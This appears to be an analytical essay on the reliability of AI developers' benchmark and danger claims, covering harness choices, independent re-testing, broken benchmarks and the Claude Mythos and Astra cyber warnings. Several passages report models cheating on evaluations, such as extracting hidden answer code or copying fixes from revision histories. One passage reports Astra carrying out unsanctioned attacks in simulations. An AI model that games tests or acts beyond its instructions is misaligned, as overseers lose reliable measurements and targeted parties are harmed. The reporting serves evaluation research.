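The argument for using the 62.7% score is that it can be compared across companies. Epoch AI warns that customizing the harness for each model makes models hard to compare directly and risks tuning the harness to the test. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so Astra's near-perfect score with a special harness doesn't show that it is the better model. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

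But testing models under identical conditions can still be unfair. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards it may lower their scores more than those of a model trained differently. According to Epoch AI, another developer, MiniMax, also reported a difference of 23 percentage points on another benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

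The 99.9% score is arguably closer to what users get, because OpenAI says it uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. TNW objects that the score belongs to an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. That seems too strict, because most customers use Astra through ChatGPT or Codex, which are also assembled systems, and TNW notes that any developer can call the same features. The higher score is also more useful for judging danger, since people who want to misuse a model will not choose a harness that lowers its performance.

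The 62.7% score is the right one for ranking Astra against other models, but 99.9% is a better estimate of what Astra can do in practice. The 99.9% score should not be compared with another model's score on the Standard harness. The claim that Astra matched people has the same limitation. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize measured this with the Provider Adapter.

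Neither score shows that Astra can do everything a person can. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

### What the developers disclosed, and who noticed

When OpenAI announced o3, readers learned more about the ARC-AGI test than about the FrontierMath test. ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI test itself and published the number of samples, the cost and the training data at the time of the announcement, while OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test in-house. A careful reader of Epoch's paper could learn that day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but not that it owned the problems. By January 21, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) had covered the dispute over this arrangement in the business press. Epoch's independent score came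 almost three months later.

Press reports in 2025 pointed out the difference between the two versions of Llama 4. The number of private tests was harder to find, because LMArena did not require companies to make all their versions public. Singh and colleagues revealed it. They had entered models on the leaderboard and learned from its organizers that some companies were testing many versions at once.

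ARC Prize published Astra's lower score, 62.7%, on launch day. OpenAI disclosed its choice of harness the same day, but its footnote did not give that score. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) led with the lower figure, and Simon Willison gave both scores on his blog. TNW admits that its launch report compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

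OpenAI also changed other scores after publishing the announcement. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's rate of hallucination, or making things up, on an internal test had dropped from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and has since returned to 87.8%. Some changes favored competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark.

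OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of available performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores had changed so close to a launch, when developers are often still settling the model version and test settings. He wants companies that revise a published score to report what they changed in the test. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, thought re-running tests under different conditions might also serve OpenAI's marketing. They noted that Astra's system card did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so outsiders cannot tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is within normal variation.

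## How closely developers' scores match independent tests

The disputes over o3, Llama 4 and Astra became public because somebody noticed something odd, so they can't show how often developers' scores are misleading. Two projects have compared developers' scores with independent results across more models. One found no significant difference, while the other found that developers' scores were 5 points higher on average.

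### Epoch's eight models

Epoch AI compared eight developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the graduate science benchmark GPQA, with the scores from its own tests. It used one model from each developer, the best performer among those it had tested. Most of the developers' figures came from release papers, blog posts or model documentation. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed.

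| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
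| Mistral Large | 48.6 (third party) | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by letting a model answer each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

The test could only have caught large exaggerations. A standard error is the amount by which a score typically differs from its true value by chance, and a difference usually counts as significant only if it is at least about twice that size. Grok 4's score could therefore have been 3.9 points too high, and Claude Opus 4.1's 6.2 points too high, without failing the test. If a developer added 3 points to a model's true score and the standard error were 2.6, Epoch's method would flag the exaggeration about one time in five. If the developer added 5 points, the method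 would flag it just under half the time.

Six of the seven developers other than Mistral reported higher scores than Epoch measured, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. If Epoch's errors are independent of one another, the 95% range for that average runs from the developers' scores being about 1 point too low to about 3 points too high. The developers may therefore have exaggerated slightly or not at all, but an average exaggeration of 5 points on this benchmark looks unlikely.

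A score of 85% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points because there are so few questions. The developer and Epoch used the same questions, so comparing their results question by question would remove much of that uncertainty and test the match more precisely. Outsiders would need the developers' individual answers to do this, not just their totals.

The comparison also covers only one benchmark and one model per developer. Independent testing supported Llama 4 Maverick's score here, even though Meta had entered a different version of Llama 4 on LMArena. A developer's accuracy on one test is therefore limited evidence about its conduct on another.

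### Donahue's 194 pairs

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) compares developers' scores with independent ones on 15 benchmarks. It is the work of one fellow at SPAR, a research fellowship program in AI safety and governance. Donahue combined three databases: Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests; LLM Stats, which collects scores that developers have announced; and Epoch's, which contains both kinds. Donahue then used a language model to identify entries for the same model and benchmark, which left 194 pairs in which a developer and an outsider had both reported a score.

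The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.51 to 6.55. Donahue found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers, though the project's website gives the p-value for that comparison as 0.29 on one page and 0.13 on another. With either value, the two groups may still exaggerate by different amounts, but these data don't establish a difference.

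SPAR's methodology page, *How We Built This*, contains a more serious inconsistency. Its example of a pair of scores comes from MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. The page describes this 0.2-point gap as "typical of the overall mean", which can't be right if the mean is 5.0.

It may still be typical of many pairs. The width of the interval implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so many could be close to zero while a minority of 20 points or more raise the average. SPAR's results page describes the distribution as skewed toward overstatement. But the sentence could equally be a mistake, and the website doesn't explain it.

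The project's own audit lists 27 methodological problems, including a bias toward reasoning models and arbitrary cutoffs for outliers. Several pairs can also share a model or a benchmark, so the interval is too narrow unless the calculation allowed for this. The 5-point figure is reasonable evidence that developers' scores tend to be higher than outsiders', but the gaps vary so much that subtracting 5 points from any particular score would be a poor correction.

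### How honest testers get different scores

Even when both sides report honestly, there are two reasons to expect the developer's score to be higher. The developer knows which settings suit its model, and outside testers' technical mistakes mostly lower the score.

Test setups vary even for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test. Epoch AI found that four public programs for running it worded the instructions differently and used three different defaults for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which was within normal variation for such a short test. The choice of harness matters far more on tasks where the model uses tools. This may be why Epoch found small gaps between developers' scores and independent ones on GPQA Diamond, while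 Donahue found larger gaps across a broader set of benchmarks.

Outsiders who test an open model often pay another company to run it, and Epoch found that the same model scored differently depending on which company hosted it. Some hosts rejected requests, and others returned empty or shortened answers, which Epoch counted as wrong in this experiment. One host never received the setting that controls how much gpt-oss reasons, so the model performed the same at all three levels of that setting. Epoch removes nearly all such errors before it publishes its regular results, but less experienced testers may not notice them. Hosts also had more trouble with newer models, which are the ones outsiders most want to test.

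An outsider can't always avoid the problem by using the developer's own service. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, points out that people with private test questions may prefer a host that promises not to keep their data.

Developers can also raise their scores without meaning to. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers that computers can search and compare. It ran each model with many plausible prompts and found that most of the scores developers had reported were above the median across those prompts. Developers may have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development. This is a milder version of a company picking the best of 27 private entries on LMArena. The finding may not fully apply to chat models, since Epoch says prompts usually have little effect on how modern reasoning models do on simple tests.

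### How much outsiders can check

To judge whether a gap between a developer's score and an outsider's is honest, a reader needs to know how each side ran the test, and this information is usually missing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards*, for the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers working on AI testing. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, the outsiders' results included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' results included none.

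The data came from converted test records, leaderboards and volunteers, so a setting that a developer disclosed elsewhere may count as missing. But a reader who consults the public databases wouldn't find that setting there either.

Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the combinations had results from only one party. That party is usually an outsider, so the figure is not the share of developers' scores that go unchecked. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, in which models carry out tasks in several steps, and for 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

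How often testers disagree depends on which results are compared. Among all combinations that more than one party had reported, 7.2% differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Among 181 groups in which different organizations had reported the same measure, 94 (52%) differed by more than the threshold. These figures don't show whose score was higher, and the threshold doesn't account for chance.

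In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury asked whether a reader could verify a claim using only the material released with it. He graded 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and judged about 13 (21%) directly verifiable. The others failed mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or readers had no access to something the test required. The sample is small, and he graded it with his own rubric, which he presents as a proof of concept. Some claims that fail his standard can still be checked in other ways, as when Epoch ran GPQA Diamond itself.

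Safety claims were less well supported than others in a larger audit. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims and found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated. The 412 claims came from documents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from reports by HELM, an academic testing project, so the results reflect the field in general more than the few companies at the frontier.

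Developers seldom include outside tests in their reports. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, reviewed a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight contained any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two of the reports copied at least some of the rivals' scores from other documents, and only eight retested the rivals under the same conditions. Copied scores can mislead in the same way as OpenAI's launch table for Astra, which listed results from different harnesses side by side.

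Language models did the coding for this review, and no human has checked it. The sample also leaves out closed models such as Claude. A missing outside test matters more for closed models because outsiders can test them only for as long as the developer allows, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and test it later.

### Reproducible scores from flawed tests

Even with full disclosure, a score isn't meaningful if the benchmark is faulty. For about 18 months, developers used SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of programming ability. It has 500 problems from real software projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the project's code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair problems from an earlier one.

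In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some hidden tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for fixes to additional bugs that couldn't be inferred from the description.

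That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other problems but none of these would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so scores could rise only about three more points before models would have to pass flawed problems by guessing or remembering the answer.

OpenAI found evidence that models had memorized relevant material. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning contained information about that option from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the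 line numbers, when given only the problem's identification code.

An outsider who ran the same test in the same way would have got much the same score as the developer, and both scores would have partly measured memorization. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks the industry uses, but its audit is more credible because it found the fault in its own model as well as in its rivals'.

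OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with human oversight found 27.4% broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. An outsider's audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. The auditor had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

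Top scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so the leading model must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. Models may also have passed tasks by finding the answers. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after discovering that some models copied solutions from the projects' revision histories.

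Even when a model passes a test fairly, its work may not be ready to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked at code that an AI agent had written for real projects. METR estimated that code that passed all the tests would still need an average of 26 minutes of fixes before the project could accept it. The original programmers had needed 1.3 hours to do the same tasks from scratch. METR describes the estimates as very rough, and newer models may leave less to repair. But a claim that a model can do a share of programmers' work needs evidence of how much repair its code requires, as well as a pass rate.

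A model can also match its rivals on a well-known benchmark and fall well behind on others. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90% on GPQA Diamond and Claude Opus 4.6 at 91%. On PortBench, a software engineering test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI's overall rating, which combines all its benchmarks, was 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, closer to the small GPT-5.4 mini at 749 than to Claude Opus 4.6 at 999. GPQA Diamond is among the easiest benchmarks for outsiders to check, but aGPQA score that matches the developer's claim is little evidence of how the model compares with rivals on other tests.

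### When the independent result is unreliable

Independent testers face problems of their own, as METR found when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts to cheat.

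| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success credits it with work it didn't do, and discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting estimates robust.

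The outside evaluator nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its judgment relied in part on the developer's own numbers.

METR also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and that it understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on such information, and METR warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Under an arrangement like this, an unfavorable report might never reach readers.

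Academic studies have a different weakness, which is that many of them test outdated models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models. It measured how far each model was behind the best one available at the time of testing, using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and puts GPT-5 at 150. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag was growing by about 4 points a year.

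The exact size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. That figure doesn't rely on estimated dates, but researchers careful enough to record the date may also be more likely to use a recent model.

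Studies of old models would do less harm if readers knew which models were tested and how. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Their hypothetical example is a medical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning or web search, and reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

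Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the studies, and a newer model might fail at the same tasks. But where newer models do better, these papers understate what AI can now do, even if their measurements are all correct. A doctor or regulator who trusts a journal article over a launch announcement because the article's authors have nothing to sell may therefore get the less accurate picture of current models.

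## Claude Mythos Preview and claims that a model is dangerous

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The company claimed that AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI had given a similar reason for holding back GPT-2 in 2019. This time, a government institute published its own tests of Mythos Preview within about a week.

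### What Anthropic claimed and what outsiders could check

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company restricted access to the model. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic gave the same access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

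An attacker needs to find flaws and write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The announcement claimed that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at both.

The most striking evidence concerned exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post by Anthropic staff, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. They also ran each model once at each of about 7,000 points in open-source programs and graded the resulting crashes on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and no higher, while Mythos Preview reached the top level, full control of the program, in ten cases.

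Outsiders couldn't repeat these tests without the model. Most of the flaws were also secret, because over 99% were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

Anthropic did name a few patched flaws, which any expert could examine. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. According to the technical post, the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would have been hard to exploit. Anthropic left that out of the launch announcement.

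For some of the secret flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. Changing the document changes the string, so once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that the company already had it in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. This prevents the company from inventing findings later, but it doesn't prove that a flaw is serious or that the model found it without help. Maintainers see the flaw but not how Anthropic found it, much as Nate's investors saw a completed purchase but not how it was made. The partners could check more because they could run the model themselves.

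The estimate of thousands of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation. Contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if this rate held for the remaining reports, those would include over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. But they had sent the contractors the findings that looked most serious, so the 198 were not a random sample.

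### The case that the warning was marketing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, responded the next day in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that the test had been easier than a real attack because Anthropic had turned off sandboxing, which isolates a program so that a flaw in it does less damage. He added that open-weight models, in a simplified setting, could already do a fair amount of what Mythos Preview did, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "I feel that we were played," he wrote, although he agreed that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and security.

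The computer scientist Cal Newport also saw "solid incremental progress". In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he compared published scores on a cybersecurity benchmark, which were 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic later revised the Opus 4.6 score to 74%, which narrowed the gap.

Critics could also point to ways Anthropic stood to gain. The warning advertised the model's power to customers and investors, and almost nobody outside the company could contradict it. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that both companies announced in early June that they had made preliminary applications to list their shares, while sharpening their warnings about AI. Marcus described their talk of a possible slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing".

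David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, suggested that rules requiring costly safety systems could shut out smaller rivals while making the large developers look like more dependable investments, according to Voice of Sikkim's summary of an Associated Press report.

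By July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar proposals for regulating the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such rules might also restrict open-weight models, which compete with all three companies' products.

Anthropic replied that it had advocated regulation for years, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say their concern is genuine. Some of their critics also have financial interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Jensen Huang, who argues that people have sometimes overstated the risks, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers.

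### The case for taking it at face value

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, urged governments to act on the warning. Its paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* called the model and the trend behind it a national security risk. The paper cited independent evaluations as well as Anthropic's own, and noted that models had already shown sophisticated cyber capabilities throughout 2025.

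Some of the partners' experience supported this view. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new types of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded high-severity and critical flaws exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May.

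Such a rise could have happened even if Mythos Preview was no better than older models at finding flaws. Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before trying Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

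A start-up called AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than the curl result, because recognizing a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding one in a whole program. AISLE also sells its own security technology, so it benefits if customers think they don't need Mythos Preview.

Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was unclear. The model may have helped defenders mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws were serious. Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their greatest concern in internal testing had been the model's ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

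### What the UK's tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' cyber capabilities since 2023. It doesn't sell AI, so it doesn't have the commercial motive that critics attributed to Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an exercise at that level before April 2025.

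Those exercises test separate skills, so AISI also uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps out of 32 |
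|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not stated |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as that between 3 and 6 successes in 10 attempts would occur by chance more than a third of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives other evidence of improvement. The later version completed a second simulation, involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the earlier version had never completed it.

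According to Epoch, the later version was the one Anthropic had given its partners in April, so AISI's first results understated how capable the partners' model was. The opposite happened with o3, whose announced scores were higher than those of the version customers later received. Sceptics also used comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to argue that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's scores on expert tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Epoch found that some of these comparisons had used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others relied on benchmarks too easy to separate the two models.

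AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Its simulated networks had no staff defending them and lacked security tools that real networks often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. In July, AISI also reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason to check how models succeeded.

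But some features of AISI's tests make a model look weaker than it is. Performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker with more money could expect better results. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) judged that AISI's analysis supported Anthropic's claims, and highlighted Drew Breunig's argument that defenders would now have to outspend attackers.

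### Whether the model was close to trend

In May METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a time horizon requires a model to succeed only half the time, which is a low bar for work that has to be reliable. He also cited a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos Preview was close to trend on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a much broader measure than METR's.

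Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam found the model well above the trend for Anthropic's own models but only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's, which would suggest that Anthropic had mostly caught up with its rival. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed whether Naam's analysis was meaningful.

Anthropic's warning was about cyber capabilities, so it could be correct even if Marcus and Naam are right about AI in general. Epoch built a separate index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied some of the scores themselves, but much of the improvement came from AISI's simulations.

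AISI's results also answer part of Marcus's objection about reliability, because AISI measures the length of cyber task a model completes 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI had no tasks hard enough to measure its limit. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models had started a faster trend, and six tasks is a small sample.

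A model can be on trend and still be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, says that current cyber capabilities follow a longstanding trend and still pose credible risks to critical infrastructure. What an attacker can do with a model depends on its absolute level of capability, while the trend matters more for how much warning defenders had.

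### OpenAI's classification of Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities by level and sets out when the company will apply stronger safeguards. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that it had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

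"Cannot rule out" is a weak claim because it is true whenever tests are inconclusive, even if the model later turns out to be below the threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and had not yet classified the model. The statement was a reason for precautions, but outsiders could learn little from it about what Astra could do.

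On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further tests had convinced it that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. By OpenAI's definition, this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This claim goes further than anything AISI had shown for Mythos Preview, which it tested on simulated targets with no active defenses.

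Two days later OpenAI launched the model with limits on its strongest cyber tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT may ask a user to review an action it has flagged, and the task stops if the request came through OpenAI's API. These limits also keep ordinary customers from checking the Critical rating.

No outside body appears to have published a test of that rating. On September 28, AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than previous OpenAI models did. The result is worrying because Astra did things nobody asked it to do, but it does not confirm OpenAI's Critical rating, which concerns what the model can do when asked.

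### When a warning is costly enough to believe

Economists call a statement a costly signal if making it requires a sacrifice that someone with nothing true to report would be unwilling to make. A developer that restricts a model after warning about it gives up sales, so its warning should be better evidence than one from a developer that sells the model normally and gives up almost nothing.

But the warning also brings publicity, which can repay the cost. Suppose a developer gains P from the publicity and loses C by restricting its model. If the model really is dangerous, restricting it also saves the developer H, the damage it would suffer from lawsuits or new regulation after an attack. A developer that cares only about these sums will restrict a dangerous model if P + H is greater than C, and a harmless one if P alone is greater than C. The restriction therefore distinguishes a dangerous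 model from a harmless one only when:

P < C < P + H

Suppose, for illustration, that restricting a model costs its developer $200 million and avoids $300 million in damage if the model is dangerous. If the publicity is worth $50 million, the developer gains $150 million by restricting a dangerous model and loses $150 million by restricting a harmless one, so the warning is good evidence of danger. If the publicity is worth $250 million, the developer gains in both cases, so the warning is not evidence of danger.

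The cost of withholding a model also depends on how much better it is than the one the developer already sells. If it is only slightly better, the developer loses little, because most customers will buy the older one. If Marcus was right that Mythos Preview was an incremental improvement, restricting it cost Anthropic little and was weak evidence that the model was dangerous. If it was a large improvement, Anthropic gave up much more. People hearing the claim can't work out how much the restriction cost without already knowing something about the model.

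Some of Anthropic's costs were smaller than they looked. The $100 million in credits was an upper limit, presumably valued at the price customers pay, while Anthropic's own cost was only the computing used. The credits also introduced large companies to a product they would later have to pay for. The $4 million in donations was a real but small expense. Anthropic also lost sales by keeping Mythos Preview from the public, but it has not published an estimate of how much.

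The restrictions have lasted longer than the publicity. On October 6, six months after the announcement, Anthropic still required security professionals to apply for access to its models' advanced cyber capabilities, though it had expanded the program to three levels. A company that wanted only headlines could have dropped the restrictions by then. But Anthropic now also sells vetted access, and the companies that buy it may value its exclusivity.

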